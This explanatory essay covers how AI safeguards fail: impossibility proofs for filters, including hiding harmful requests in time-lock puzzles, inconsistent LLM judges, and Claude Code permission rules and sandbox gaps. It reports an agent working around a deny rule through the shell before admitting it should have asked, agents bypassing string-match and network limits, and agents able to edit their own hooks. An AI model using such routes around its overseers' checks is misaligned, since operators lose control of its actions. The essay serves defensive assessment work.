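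Published benchmarks have a related weakness. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examined seven public benchmarks for software that checks text against written rules, using a simple model that sees only which words occur in the text, not the rule. On four of the seven, this model did so well that a high score by a more sophisticated detector couldn't show that the detector had used the rule. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random violation above a random compliant case, so guessing scores 0.5. The simple model scored 0.982 on one benchmark and 0.957 on another, even though human experts had labelled the cases in the second.

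Sadhu and colleagues attribute this to how people write such cases. An author who decides that a case is a violation before describing it tends to choose words that reveal the decision. One benchmark even stated the outcome of each case, such as a fine for privacy violations. When the researchers deleted those statements, their own detector's score fell only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the rest of the text still indicated the answer.

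A fairer test would start from the harm the shop's rule is meant to prevent. Someone who has never seen the list would write promises that a customer could rely on and harmless replies that mention refunds, including pairs like replies 5 and 10, in which the same words have different effects. This takes a few hours and can reveal more than testing another thousand promises that contain "refund".

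### What computability theory rules out

A cleverer filter might examine what a text does and ignore its spelling. If the text is a computer program, Rice's theorem limits how well any filter can do this. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, such as "orders a refund for some input", unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as "contains the word 'refund'".

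We can see why by supposing that somebody had built a perfect checker for programs that order refunds. Take any program A and any input i, and write a new program T that does two things:

1. It runs A on i and discards whatever A outputs.
2. It orders a refund.

T orders a refund exactly when A finishes on i, so a perfect checker could determine whether A ever finishes by checking whether T orders a refund. A and i can be any program and input. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program finishes, so the perfect checker can't exist.

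The theorem assumes unlimited memory and rules out only a checker that always answers and is never wrong. It is still possible to build a checker that blocks every program it can't analyse, or one that accepts only programs written in a restricted language whose behaviour is easy to determine. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the shop's assistant, which sends sentences rather than programs. It matters more for an agent that writes and runs code, because it gives an assessor good reason to disbelieve any vendor who claims to recognise every malicious program without false alarms.

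In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to filters on language models that handle code. They acknowledged that the theorem does not strictly apply, because real inputs and memory are finite, but cited malware detection as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice. They then proved a second result that does hold for outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can follow an instruction to rewrite its output by some reversible scheme, that the user may be able to reverse the scheme, and that the filter has no information about which scheme the user knows. It also requires that if the filter blocks a text, it must block every disguised version from which the user could recover that text.

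Suppose a filter permits some texts and forbids others. We can pair equal numbers of texts from the two groups. This pairing is itself a reversible scheme, so each permitted text in a pair could be the disguised form of its forbidden partner. The requirement would then force the filter to block the permitted text, which is a contradiction. Therefore, the only filters that satisfy the requirement are those that permit everything or nothing.

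This result is strong mainly because it requires a filter to block any text that might carry a forbidden meaning to someone. Few operators would require that. Glukhov and colleagues add that models make mistakes when they follow complicated schemes, although tools can help. They also note that a real attacker seldom knows which texts the filter permits, and so can't design the convenient pairing used in the proof.

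How much the result matters also depends on the harm the filter is meant to stop. Dangerous technical information is just as dangerous when disguised, because the recipient can recover all of it. A disguised promise of a refund is much less useful to a customer, who would have to convince a manager that a seemingly unrelated sentence was a promise to pay.

The paper's last argument is that even a filter that judges every text perfectly can fail, because a user can request harmless parts of a harmful whole in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. An operator could restrict the model to a fixed set of approved outputs, but Glukhov and colleagues note that this would make the model much less useful.

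### Filters with less computing power than the model

Operators usually want a filter to use much less computing power than the model it guards. A filter with the model's abilities would need about as much, and somebody would have to make sure that it was safe too. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that the gap in computing power between filter and model can be enough to hide a harmful request from the filter.

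The main theorem applies to any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough. For each such source, there is a model and an adversarial source whose prompts make the model produce harmful output, but any filter that runs significantly faster than the model will fail to tell the two sources apart.

The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which somebody can set quickly but which take a long time to solve, however many computers work on them at once. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the solver must calculate

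r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p × q for two prime numbers p and q.

"Mod n" means the remainder after division by n. As far as anyone knows, a solver who has only n must start with r and square t times in sequence, each time using the previous result. The setter knows p and q, so can first replace the huge exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

In a toy example, p = 5, q = 11, n = pq = 55, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver starts with r and squares ten times, taking the remainder modulo 55 each time, which gives 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and finally 16. The setter first reduces the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 modulo (p − 1)(q − 1) = 40, which leaves 24, and then computes 2^24 mod 55, which is also 16. The shortcut hardly matters with numbers this small. If n has hundreds of digits and t is in the billions, the setter finishes almost at once, while the solver must do billions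 of squarings.

In the proof, the solution to such a puzzle unlocks an encrypted harmful request. Innocent prompts vary in wording, and the adversary hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in that variation, so the resulting prompts look statistically like innocent ones. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but the filter doesn't have enough time to detect the request.

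Another of the paper's theorems covers filters on a model's output. Such a filter can fail even if it runs for longer than the model, but only when the harm is hard to recognise in the text. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to determine. Their example of a difficult case is a business plan that saves money by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients. A promise of a refund is an easy case, because any shop clerk can spot one. The theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt that somebody could build a good filter for the shop's replies. A word list fails on them because it does not check their meaning, and extra computing time would not change that.

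Ball and colleagues prove that some models exist for which no fast filter works, but they leave open whether any model on sale is among them. Their conclusion that nobody can achieve safety by designing filters outside a model's internals is therefore stronger than their proof. They concede that the model they constructed may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses which at first looked artificial have often led to real attacks. Their example is a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a system for running automated contracts, in which an attacker stole more than $60 million by using a weakness that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The example is a fair reason not to dismiss a result because its construction looks odd, but it doesn't show how many odd constructions become practical.

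### The worst case and the usual case

An engineer could accept these theorems and still object that they are about the worst case. A checker could give the right answer on every program a company will ever run without contradicting Rice's theorem. No developer would deliberately build the puzzle-solving model of Ball and colleagues. An engineer choosing between two filters learns more from testing them on a thousand real messages than from a proof that some message will defeat both.

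That is a good objection if customers write their messages without regard to the filter. An attacker, however, looks for inputs on which the filter fails. If one wording in a million gets through, ordinary users will hardly ever hit on it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The average failure rate on ordinary messages therefore has little to do with the harm an attacker can cause.

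The opponent still has to find the input, though, and a theorem that one exists may not show how much work the search would take. If it takes a week to obtain a false promise worth $40, the shop has little to fear. But there is evidence that the search can be short for simple string matching. Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data* reports that agents tested by the security lab Irregular got past a string-match rule in 107 of 120 runs. The lab had deliberately chosen a setting in which the models' own refusals would play little part.

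An assessor can therefore use the theory to reject claims of complete protection, but has to attack the actual system to find out how much protection it gives.

### Rules that name the harm in ordinary language

The shop could replace its word list with the rule "The assistant must not promise customers their money back." A sensible person applying this rule would classify all ten replies correctly if they could also see the customers' questions. The rule describes the harm itself, so the shop wouldn't need to add an entry for each new wording.

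But someone or something, usually another language model or a classifier trained for the purpose, has to judge whether a reply is a promise, because software can't apply this sentence just by matching text. Clear cases such as reply 1 should cause little trouble, but "Customers in your position usually get their money back" is harder. A manager might call it a description of past practice, while the customer takes it as a promise. A person can therefore understand the rule and still be unable to predict the verdict without knowing who or what will apply it.

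Even strong models often disagree when they apply the same text. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three models the complete text of the specification that OpenAI publishes for its models' behaviour. Each judged whether responses by OpenAI's models were compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also calculated Fleiss' kappa, which is

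κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The three judges' score was 0.42, which implies that judges giving the same mix of verdicts at random would have agreed about 48% of the time.

The method of combining the judges' verdicts therefore had a large effect. Among the scenarios on which OpenAI's models differed most, Zhang and colleagues found that all five models broke the specification in 9.7% by majority vote of the judges, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. The researchers had designed the scenarios to set one value against another, so judges would probably agree more often on everyday cases, but an attacker has good reason to look for difficult ones.

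Courts face the same problem with statutes and have developed standard principles, called canons, for interpreting them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives models interpretive instructions based on legal canons. It also tests a process that repeatedly rewrites rules to make them less ambiguous. Both methods reduced inconsistency, though the paper claims only "initial promise" for them.

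A study at Reddit gives an idea of how much clearer wording can help. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), O'Herlihy and Català asked an auditing model to examine decisions to approve or remove posts. The auditor had to cite a rule and state whether the rules could also justify the opposite decision. For 37,286 decisions from one large community, the researchers repeated the audit with three versions of the same rules:

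| Text given to the auditor | Decisions for which the rules could also support the opposite |
|---|---|
| Headings only | 18.2% |
| Headings with short descriptions and examples | 8.8% |
| Full text with exceptions and worked examples | 7.4% |

Short descriptions brought most of the improvement. The shop could probably get much of that benefit by adding a sentence on what counts as a promise and two or three borderline examples. O'Herlihy and Català think rules can be too specific, because very specific policies can create loopholes. The shop's word list is an extreme case of such a policy.

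Better wording doesn't make the auditor consistent. The researchers chose 100 contested decisions, half of them because the verdict had changed in earlier runs, and had the auditor assess each one 1,000 times at a low-randomness setting. It called 44 of them indefensible in more than 10% but fewer than 90% of the runs. A reviewer who sees one of those verdicts can't assume the next run will repeat it, so a rule that depends on such verdicts is not auditable as defined at the start.

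### Decisions that cite a real rule

An operator might ask the judge to name the rule behind each verdict, so that software can check the citation. O'Herlihy and Català tested this idea on 1,000 cases. They left 800 unaltered, reversed the decision in 123, and in 77 based the decision on a rule that did not properly support it (false grounding). They then applied two checks: one used the auditor's word probabilities to estimate its confidence that the decision was defensible, and the other compared the wording of the cited rule with the actual rules.

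Together, the checks detected 115 of the 123 reversed decisions (93%) and 54 of the 77 cases with false grounding (70%). The second figure is uncertain because the paper's more detailed breakdown lists only 38 of the same 77 cases as caught, which would make the detection rate 49%.

The checks caught decisions that cited nonexistent rules, because the cited wording matched nothing in the rules and the auditor was highly confident that the decisions were indefensible. The 39 decisions that escaped cited real rules, so comparing the wording revealed nothing wrong, and the auditor's confidence in them appeared about the same as in ordinary decisions. About three-quarters of them cited a rule that calls for a judgement about subjective content. None involved the paper's separate category of "Vague Directives", so the problem was more with rules that leave room for interpretation than with badly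 drafted ones. All 39 approved a post that moderators should have removed, according to the reference labels.

The check on the judge has the same gap between form and meaning. Suppose the shop's policy also contains the sentence "The assistant may explain how returns usually work", and the judge cites it when approving "Customers in your position usually get their money back." Software can confirm that the sentence is in the policy, but deciding whether it covers this reply would take another judgement.

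A correct citation doesn't show that the judge used the rule. Sadhu and colleagues tested several guard models, which are trained to screen text for violations. In their example, a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company keeps it for 400. The guard correctly flags this, but it also flags the case when the researchers remove the rule or replace it with an unrelated one. Some guards never receive the operator's rule, so changing it can't affect their verdicts. But one that did receive the rule correctly located the governing clause 91% to 95% of the time, yet hardly changed its verdicts when the researchers replaced that clause with one permitting the conduct. Of the methods they tested, only step-by-step reasoning avoided the problem.

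An assessor can run the same test on the shop's judge. She changes the rule to "The assistant may promise customers their money back" and submits the ten replies again. If the judge still reports the five promises as violations, it is probably reacting to mentions of money, and editing the rule will barely change what it blocks.

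## Tracing whether a permission rule covers every route to the action

Rules for coding agents often name a tool, a command or a folder, which software can match without a model, so they avoid the disputes over meaning that arise with the shop's judge. Such a rule can still fail if the software applies it to something other than what its author intended, or if the agent can get the same result without going through the check. An assessor can find many of these failures by tracing a single request from the model to the file it changes.

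### How a tool call meets the rules

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It works on a developer's computer, where it edits files and runs commands in the shell, the text interface through which people start programs. The model itself can't touch a file. It writes a tool call, which is a structured request such as "use the Edit tool to replace this line in this file", and the harness decides whether to carry it out. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes the process, which runs roughly as follows:

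1. The harness runs any hooks, which are small checking programs that the developer has added. A hook can block the call outright.
2. It compares the call with the deny rules. If one matches, it refuses the call.
3. It compares the call with the ask rules. If one matches, a person has to approve the call.
4. It compares the call with the allow rules. If one matches, the call goes ahead without a prompt.
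5. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the session's permission mode. In Manual mode, the agent can read files in the project freely but needs approval to edit them or to run most shell commands.

The first rule that matches in this order decides the outcome, however broad or narrow it is. If a deny rule covers every command for Amazon's cloud service, an allow rule for one harmless command among them has no effect. A single shell line can chain several commands, so the harness splits it up before matching. It blocks the whole line if any part is forbidden, and approves the line automatically only if every part is acceptable. If the harness can't work out a line's structure, it prompts a person for approval.

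OpenAI divides the work differently in Codex, its coding agent. Codex relies on a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a program, and everything it starts, can reach. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, the default settings let commands write inside the project folder and read most of the computer, but not use the network. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must ask for permission. OpenAI explains that under the "on-request" policy, Codex works freely within the sandbox and asks before going beyond it.

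A reader can answer both questions from Claude Code's permission rules, but only for the tools those rules cover. Claude Code also has a sandbox, which developers have to switch on. Many will write a deny rule first because it takes one line.

### One line and two folders

Laura Bell Main (2026), in *Claude Code deny rules*, describes how such a line went wrong. She was building a course on secure software in two repositories, which are project folders with a recorded history. One held the course's code. The other held its lessons, full of fake passwords and insecure programs for learners to find. Each repository had a folder called "content". To stop the agent from editing the one in the code repository, the settings file there contained this deny rule:

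`Edit(./content/**)`

The asterisks stand for everything inside the folder. Bell Main read the line as "don't edit this repository's content folder", which is a natural reading of a line in that repository's own settings. In Claude Code, however, a path beginning with "./" starts from the current directory, the folder the agent is working in at that moment. Her session began in the code repository and then moved to the other one to work on the lessons. From then on, the rule blocked the edits she wanted made to the lessons and no longer protected the folder she had written it for.

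When the agent first met the refusal, it told her that the edit tool wouldn't work on that folder and that it would make the change through the shell. The rule didn't check the shell, so the agent could still reach the same files. She replied that she had fixed the permissions and that it should carry on. When the refusal came up again later, the agent stopped, reported that it had worked around the rule more than once, and added, "I should have asked first."

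Bell Main had also misunderstood the refusal, thinking a safety filter was reacting to the insecure examples until the agent traced the refusal to the settings file. This is one developer's account, and part of the diagnosis comes from the agent, but Anthropic's documentation confirms both the meaning of "./" and the gap in the rule's coverage.

The earlier notation separates the two mistakes. Let F be the code repository's content folder and D the current directory. Then

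R(x) = block if x uses a covered tool on a file in D/content, and

x is in H if x changes a file in F by any means.

R blocks everything in H only if D/content is the same folder as F and the rule covers every tool that can change a file. Neither condition held throughout the session. Taken alone, the rule had these effects:

| Current directory | Edit tool changes the protected folder | Another route changes the protected folder | Edit tool changes the lessons |
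|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Lessons repository | Not blocked | Not blocked | Blocked |

Bell Main wanted the rule to block everything in the first two columns and nothing in the third. By that standard, it gave the right result in two of the six cases, both in the top row and involving the edit tool. A developer who tested the rule in the repository where she wrote it, with the tool it names, would have seen only those two cases.

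The unwanted refusals at least drew attention to the problem. Another deny rule in the same project, meant to keep the agent from reading a credentials file, also began with "./". When the session moved, the file lost its protection, and no message appeared because a rule that matches nothing produces no refusals. *Claude Code deny rules*, a glossary entry by the software vendor PromptLayer, recommends rules with the same prefix for credentials and calls them "a hard boundary".

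The case suggests four questions to ask about any permission rule. Does the rule interpret the request the same way as the program that carries it out? Does every route to the action go through the rule? What happens if the check fails or is missing? Can the agent edit the check?

### Do the rule and the program interpret the request identically?

The current directory isn't the only context that changes the meaning of a rule in Claude Code. A path with a single leading slash can refer to three different places, depending on where the developer writes it:

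| Where "/secrets" appears | Folder it refers to |
|---|---|
| Permission rule in the project's settings | "secrets" in the session's main working folder |
| Permission rule in the developer's personal settings | "secrets" in the folder that holds those settings |
| Sandbox settings | "secrets" at the top level of the disk |

What a rule covers also depends on which list it is in. `Edit(src/**)` in the allow list covers only the "src" folder directly inside the current directory, but in the deny list it covers folders of that name at any depth below the current directory. This difference makes the rules more restrictive, so it is probably deliberate. Among permission rules, a deny rule overrides any allow rule, but when two of the sandbox's settings for reading files overlap, the one with the narrower path applies.

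Some lines in the settings file have no effect. Claude Code has a Write tool, so a developer might reasonably put `Write(docs/**)` in the deny list to protect a folder of documents. The harness accepts this line but never checks file changes against it, because it checks them all against Edit rules. A reviewer who reads only the settings file would conclude that the folder is safe.

A reader can still work out the verdict R(x), but x has to include the current directory, the settings file and the list, none of which appears in the text of the rule. An assessor should write these down beside each rule, or ask for a path that needs less context. A full path from the top of the disk means the same folder wherever the agent is working, but it suits a shared settings file less well because colleagues may keep the repository in different places.

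The file or site that the harness checks can also differ from the one the action reaches. A file can have a second name, called a symbolic link, so a harness that checks only the name in the request may approve a change to a different file. Anthropic applies a deny rule if either the link or the file behind it matches, and an allow rule only if both do. When a file tool then opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the same place. Rules on web addresses inside shell commands are much weaker, and Anthropic calls them fragile. The harness compares the text of the command with the rule, but the program that runs may follow a redirect from the approved site to another one.

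### Does every route to the effect pass the rule?

Guidance from the University of Vermont points out that Claude Code can reach a user's files both through its built-in file tools and through the shell, and that a control on one path doesn't automatically cover the other. Anthropic's documentation allows a slightly finer map for a rule such as Bell Main's:

| Route to the file | Deny rule on the folder, sandbox off | Sandbox on shell commands |
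|---|---|---|
| Built-in edit tools | Covered | Not covered |
| Shell commands for files that the harness recognises | Covered | Covered |
| Other programs started from the shell, which open the file themselves | Not covered | Covered |
| Separate tool servers on the same computer | Not covered | Not covered |

Bell Main's agent used the route in the third row. The harness can't detect what a program will do once it is running, because the file's name may not appear in the command. The operating system handles every attempt to open a file, so a limit at that level works no matter which program makes the attempt.

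Neither column covers every row, so a developer needs both controls. Claude Code adds the paths in its permission rules to the sandbox's own list, so once the sandbox is on, a single deny rule applies to both the edit tools and programs started from the shell. Tool servers, which connect the agent to other software, still run outside the sandbox. A developer can deny a server's tools by name, or run the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine, which Anthropic recommends for putting everything behind one boundary.

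AWS designed Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, to make permission rules cover every route to an action. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), the operating system blocks every way out of the sandbox except four checkpoints, which handle shell commands, Python code, tool servers and network traffic. All four apply the same default-deny policy, so a rule about a customer-data folder applies whether a shell command or a Python script reads the file. An assessor would need to know that if a developer grants the agent direct access to a file, the operating system limits that access but the policy does not apply to it. AWS's Marc Brooker also concedes that the checkpoints add complex code that users have to trust, and that a bug in it could let an action bypass the policy.

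On some routes, a check runs only if the agent chooses to call it. In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, Meiklejohn (2026) had hoped that a gate written as code would force his agent to comply where written notes had not, but the gate failed because the agent could skip it. He concluded that optional mechanical guards are no better than notes. After the gate began to work, a change to a chat animation still took his app down, through an error the gate didn't test for.

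An assessor will find more routes by working backwards from the effect than by starting from the rule. For the content folder, she would list every program on the computer that can write to it, then check which of them the agent can start, directly or through another program.

### What happens when the check errs or is missing, and can the agent edit it?

A check fails open if it lets the action through when something goes wrong with the check, and fails closed if it blocks the action. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook in Claude Code blocks a call only if the hook ends with one particular exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. If the hook crashes or returns a different error, the action goes ahead unless the developer has set the hook to block on failure.

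Her own hooks had this weakness. They could not handle several kinds of path, including links and paths written relative to another folder, and they reported success if a helper program was missing.

Sandboxes can fail open too. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, the agent by default runs its commands without one. An organisation can change a setting so that the program refuses to start instead. GitLab, whose agents run in a sandbox built on Anthropic's software, says its jobs also continue unprotected by default, with a warning in the log. Administrators can now make such jobs fail. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub Copilot aggiunge una sandbox locale* reports that GitHub's Copilot app has the opposite default, so a command fails if the computer can't enforce the sandbox's policy. Vendors may choose to fail open so that developers can keep working when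 a component breaks, but a team can then go for months without noticing that it has no sandbox.

A rule can also be missing because the harness never loaded it. Claude Code reads a project's shared settings only from the folder in which it is working. If a developer starts a session in a subfolder or a different repository, the deny rules in those settings don't apply, even if their paths are correct. Personal settings and settings managed centrally by an organisation load everywhere.

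A rule that loads and works can still fail if the agent can edit the file that contains it. Another AI agent reviewed Bell Main's setup and found that neither the settings file nor the hooks were protected against edits. Nobody had changed them, but she believed that nothing would have stopped the agent from doing so. That may be too strong, because Claude Code treats its settings folder as a protected path. The outcome depends on the permission mode, and one mode skips the prompt entirely. The sandbox gives firmer protection by refusing any shell command that writes to those settings, even if an allow rule covers the path. Codex also makes its settings folder within the project read-only. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists blocking such writes among its mandatory controls, because hooks and tool servers often run outside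 the sandbox.

Extensions also need checking, because they can bypass a permission rule. Claude Code lets users install "mods", which run their own code inside the program. On a computer without centrally managed settings or a business login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would refuse. Deny rules take precedence over other permission rules, but not always over extensions a user installs.

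### What a sandbox leaves open

A permission rule allows or blocks a request before it runs, based on the request's text, while a sandbox limits the running program whatever the request looked like. Anthropic says the sandbox therefore still applies when a permitted command does more than its name suggests, but warns that the sandbox is "not a complete isolation boundary".

By default, sandboxed commands in both Claude Code and Codex can read most files on the computer, including some that may contain passwords or keys, because many development tools need files from outside the project. OpenAI acknowledges this as a trade-off.

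Claude Code can also ask to rerun a failed command outside its sandbox, because some programs don't work inside it. In most modes, a person or a second model reviews that request. But if an allow rule matches the command, the rule also covers the retry, and the command runs unrestricted without a prompt. A developer who wrote the rule to save clicks may not have intended this. She can turn off these retries with a setting.

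Network limits also have gaps. Claude Code's sandbox checks the name of the site a program asks for, but by default it doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. If the developer allows a large site where anyone can store files, the agent could send private data there. Anthropic also warns that a program may be able to reach a site the developer hasn't allowed by misstating its destination. On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

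A sandbox doesn't restrict how an agent uses the access it has. In OpenAI's example, an agent tampers with a code-formatting tool stored inside the project. The sandbox permits the change because the agent may write to the project, but the developer's editor may later run the altered tool outside the sandbox. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read customer files and send messages could leak the files. *Claude Code Sandbox*, from the development firm makandra, advises readers to treat even the sandbox as "guardrails, not a jail".

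### Accidents and determined opponents

A permission rule on shell commands covers the form of a command that the model usually writes. Anthropic says in its documentation that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". In an earlier version, it described one built-in prompt, which appears before the agent deletes a user's whole home folder, as a "circuit breaker against model error". On this view, command patterns are meant to catch accidents, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they will stop someone who wants to get past them.

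The newsletter post *The Permissions System (Allow / Deny / Ask)*, whose full title adds that such rules are "not just security theatre", recommends setting explicit rules before a long task and notes that a user can't talk the agent out of a deny rule in chat. Suppose that over a year an agent would mistakenly try to publish unfinished code 50 times, and that 48 of those times it would write the command in its usual form. A rule denying that form takes a minute to write and would prevent 48 accidents. As with the word filters, this 96% success rate wouldn't carry over to an attacker, who can choose another form.

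Accidents can also take unusual forms. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports a developer's claim, in a since-deleted Reddit post, that Claude Code destroyed 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The agent had written its own clean-up script, whose safeguard protected linked folders at one level but not those nested further down. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, an agent was testing a check that correctly identified the home folder as dangerous to delete. The test's clean-up step then reused the variable that held the folder's name and deleted the folder. A rule that looks for dangerous deletion commands would probably have missed both accidents, because the first deletion took place inside a script and the second command would have contained a variable instead of the folder's name.

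I think such rules are worth keeping, provided that the team records what they are for. Bell Main's rule was wrong in two ways, and she discovered both because of its refusals. Such a rule becomes dangerous when somebody lists it as protection against prompt injection and therefore decides that the sandbox can stay off.

### Tests for the example rule

The obvious repair to Bell Main's rule is to delete the dot, so that the path starts from the session's main working folder. She didn't apply it straight away, because that folder depends on where a session starts, and the trouble had come from a session that started in one place and worked in another. She made the repair a separate task with tests. In the meantime she kept the session in the code repository, although the agent still changed folders once during a task.

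The table below extends her tests. Each attempt should use a dummy file, and the tester should check afterwards whether the file has changed, since a refusal message shows only that one route is closed. The agent should make the attempts itself because, according to Anthropic, commands a developer types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox. A team should also repeat the tests after updates. Before version 2.1.268, for example, a deny rule that named a folder through a link didn't apply to the folder's real location, so updating changed what the same rule blocked.

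| Test | Expected result | With the original setup |
|---|---|---|
| Edit tool changes the protected folder from the top of the code repository | Refused | Refused |
| The same, after the agent has moved to a subfolder | Refused | Goes ahead |
| The same, after the agent has moved to the lessons repository | Refused | Goes ahead |
| The same, in a new session that starts in the lessons repository | Refused | The rule doesn't load |
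| Edit tool changes the lessons after the agent has moved there | Allowed | Refused |
| A program started from the shell writes to the protected folder | Refused, file unchanged | Goes ahead |
| A request reaches the folder through a link or an indirect path | Each hook blocks it | The hooks don't handle such paths |
| A hook's helper program is missing | The hook blocks the call | Goes ahead |
| The agent edits its own settings or hooks | Refused | No project rule prevents it |

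## Checking a policy made of many rules

A policy can pass tests of every single rule and still permit harm, because the harm may take two permitted actions and no rule looks at both. Suppose a company gives its agent these permissions:

1. The agent may read the team's private notes.
2. The agent may post to the company's public page.

Both rules have good reasons. Staff ask the agent questions that only the notes can answer, and the marketing team wants it to announce events. But if the agent reads a note and then posts what it read, it has published the note, even though the policy allowed each step. In the earlier notation, R evaluates one action x at a time, so it never evaluates the sequence of two actions that causes the harm here.

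Anthropic corrected a fault of this kind in Claude Code. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package* includes a 2025 notice that the tool's built-in list of safe commands was too broad. The agent could use commands on that list to read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user.

### How many combinations a reviewer faces

A policy with n permissions contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Order also matters, because a post can leak a note only if the note was read first. Counting order doubles the number of pairs to n(n − 1), and there are n(n − 1)(n − 2) sequences of three different permissions.

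| Permissions | Pairs | Ordered pairs | Ordered sequences of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 90 | 720 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 2,450 | 117,600 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 39,800 | 7,880,400 |

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each pair needs an hour and a half to check all the pairs among 10 permissions, a working week for 50 and about four months for 200. Checking the sequences of three in the last row would take her more than a century.

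She can't safely stop at pairs, either. Suppose the agent may read private notes and save drafts in a shared folder, and a nightly job may publish whatever is in that folder. All three permissions together can put a private note on the public page, though no two of them can. The table also leaves out repeated actions, such as twenty refunds of $100.

Most combinations are irrelevant to any one harm. If 15 of the 200 permissions can read private material and 8 can send material outside the company, a leak must start at one of the 15 and end at one of the 8. The reviewer therefore has 120 pairs to check, to see whether material can get from the first permission to the second, directly or through files and other programs. Software can search a whole policy for such routes if somebody has correctly described what each permission does. Errors often come from these descriptions, because an entry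 that looks like a single narrow permission can allow thousands of different actions.

### Lists of trusted hosts

The best large measurement of this problem comes from the web. Most web pages contain scripts, small programs that the visitor's browser runs. In an attack called cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into another site's page, perhaps through a comment form that doesn't check what people type. The browser then runs it with the site's access to the visitor's account. Content Security Policy (CSP) is a web standard intended to block such scripts when the site's own checks fail. The site sends the browser a list of hosts (named servers), and the browser refuses scripts from anywhere else. Anyone can read the list and predict whether the browser will accept a script from a given host.

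In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) searched a Google index of about 100 billion pages and found 1,680,867 hosts with a Content Security Policy (CSP). About a million of these hosts ran one of five shopping applications and shared a few policies, so the researchers counted each distinct policy once, which left 26,011. Using automated checks, they found that an attacker able to insert text into a page could bypass 94.72% of these distinct policies.

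Some of those policies only logged violations or served other purposes, but the result for the 22,425 meant to restrict scripts was almost the same. The researchers also separated out 2,437 stricter policies, which avoided the two most obvious mistakes. A policy can have several of the faults below, so the figures in each column overlap.

| Fault | All policies | Policies that restrict scripts | Stricter policies |
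|---|---|---|---|
| Allows scripts written directly into the page | 84.38% | 87.63% | 0% |
| Allows scripts from any host | 22.12% | 21.48% | 0% |
| Sets no limit on plug-ins, which can run scripts | 12.04% | 9.40% | 14.28% |
| Lists a host with unsafe content | 75.81% | 79.17% | 41.65% |
| At least one of these | 94.72% | 94.68% | 51.05% |

The first three faults are misconfigurations, and a reader who knows the standard can find them in the policy's text. Many sites probably allowed scripts within the page because they would otherwise have had to rewrite large parts of their code. The fault in the listed hosts can't be found in the text because it depends on what other companies keep on their servers.

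Listing an unsafe host caused most of the failures among the stricter policies. Of the 1,244 that an attacker could bypass, 1,015 listed an unsafe host and the other 229 failed solely because of plug-ins. The true number listing an unsafe host is probably higher, since the automated search covered only a few kinds of unsafe content.

### Why trusting a host meant trusting everything on it

A developer who lists a host usually wants one script from it, such as a map or a visitor counter, but the browser accepts every script the host serves. Some hosts let anyone who requested a script determine part of its contents. Others stored a popular programming library that treats text in the page as instructions. An attacker could use either to run his own code, because the browser checked only that the script came from an approved host.

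The hosts' owners had not necessarily made a mistake. Their services were harmless until other sites began to trust anything that came from those hosts, and the owners might not know about those sites' policies. Developers could limit a policy to a particular folder on a host, but to protect privacy, browsers relaxed that limit when one address redirected to another. Weichselbaum and colleagues therefore concluded that the limit couldn't serve as protection.

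Of the 15 hosts that appeared most often in the lists, 14 had unsafe content. Nine of the 15 belonged to Google, the researchers' employer. Two entries, both for Google's visitor-counting service, were dangerous only if the policy also let scripts turn text into code, a permission found in about 82% of script lists. A reviewer who considered either the host entry or the permission alone could reasonably have approved it.

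Long lists made the problem worse. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length. If each host a careful reviewer approves has an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one of 12 is unsafe is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. Securing the ten hosts most useful to an attacker would not have helped much. Those ten were enough to bypass 68% of all policies, but the remaining hosts would still have allowed an attacker to bypass 66%.

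### Replacing host lists with one-time tokens

Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed that sites approve individual scripts instead of hosts. Each time the site sends a page, it generates an unpredictable token, puts it in the policy and attaches it to every script the developers placed there. The browser runs only scripts with the matching token. An attacker who inserts a script can know exactly how the policy works and still lack the token, which acts like a cryptographic key.

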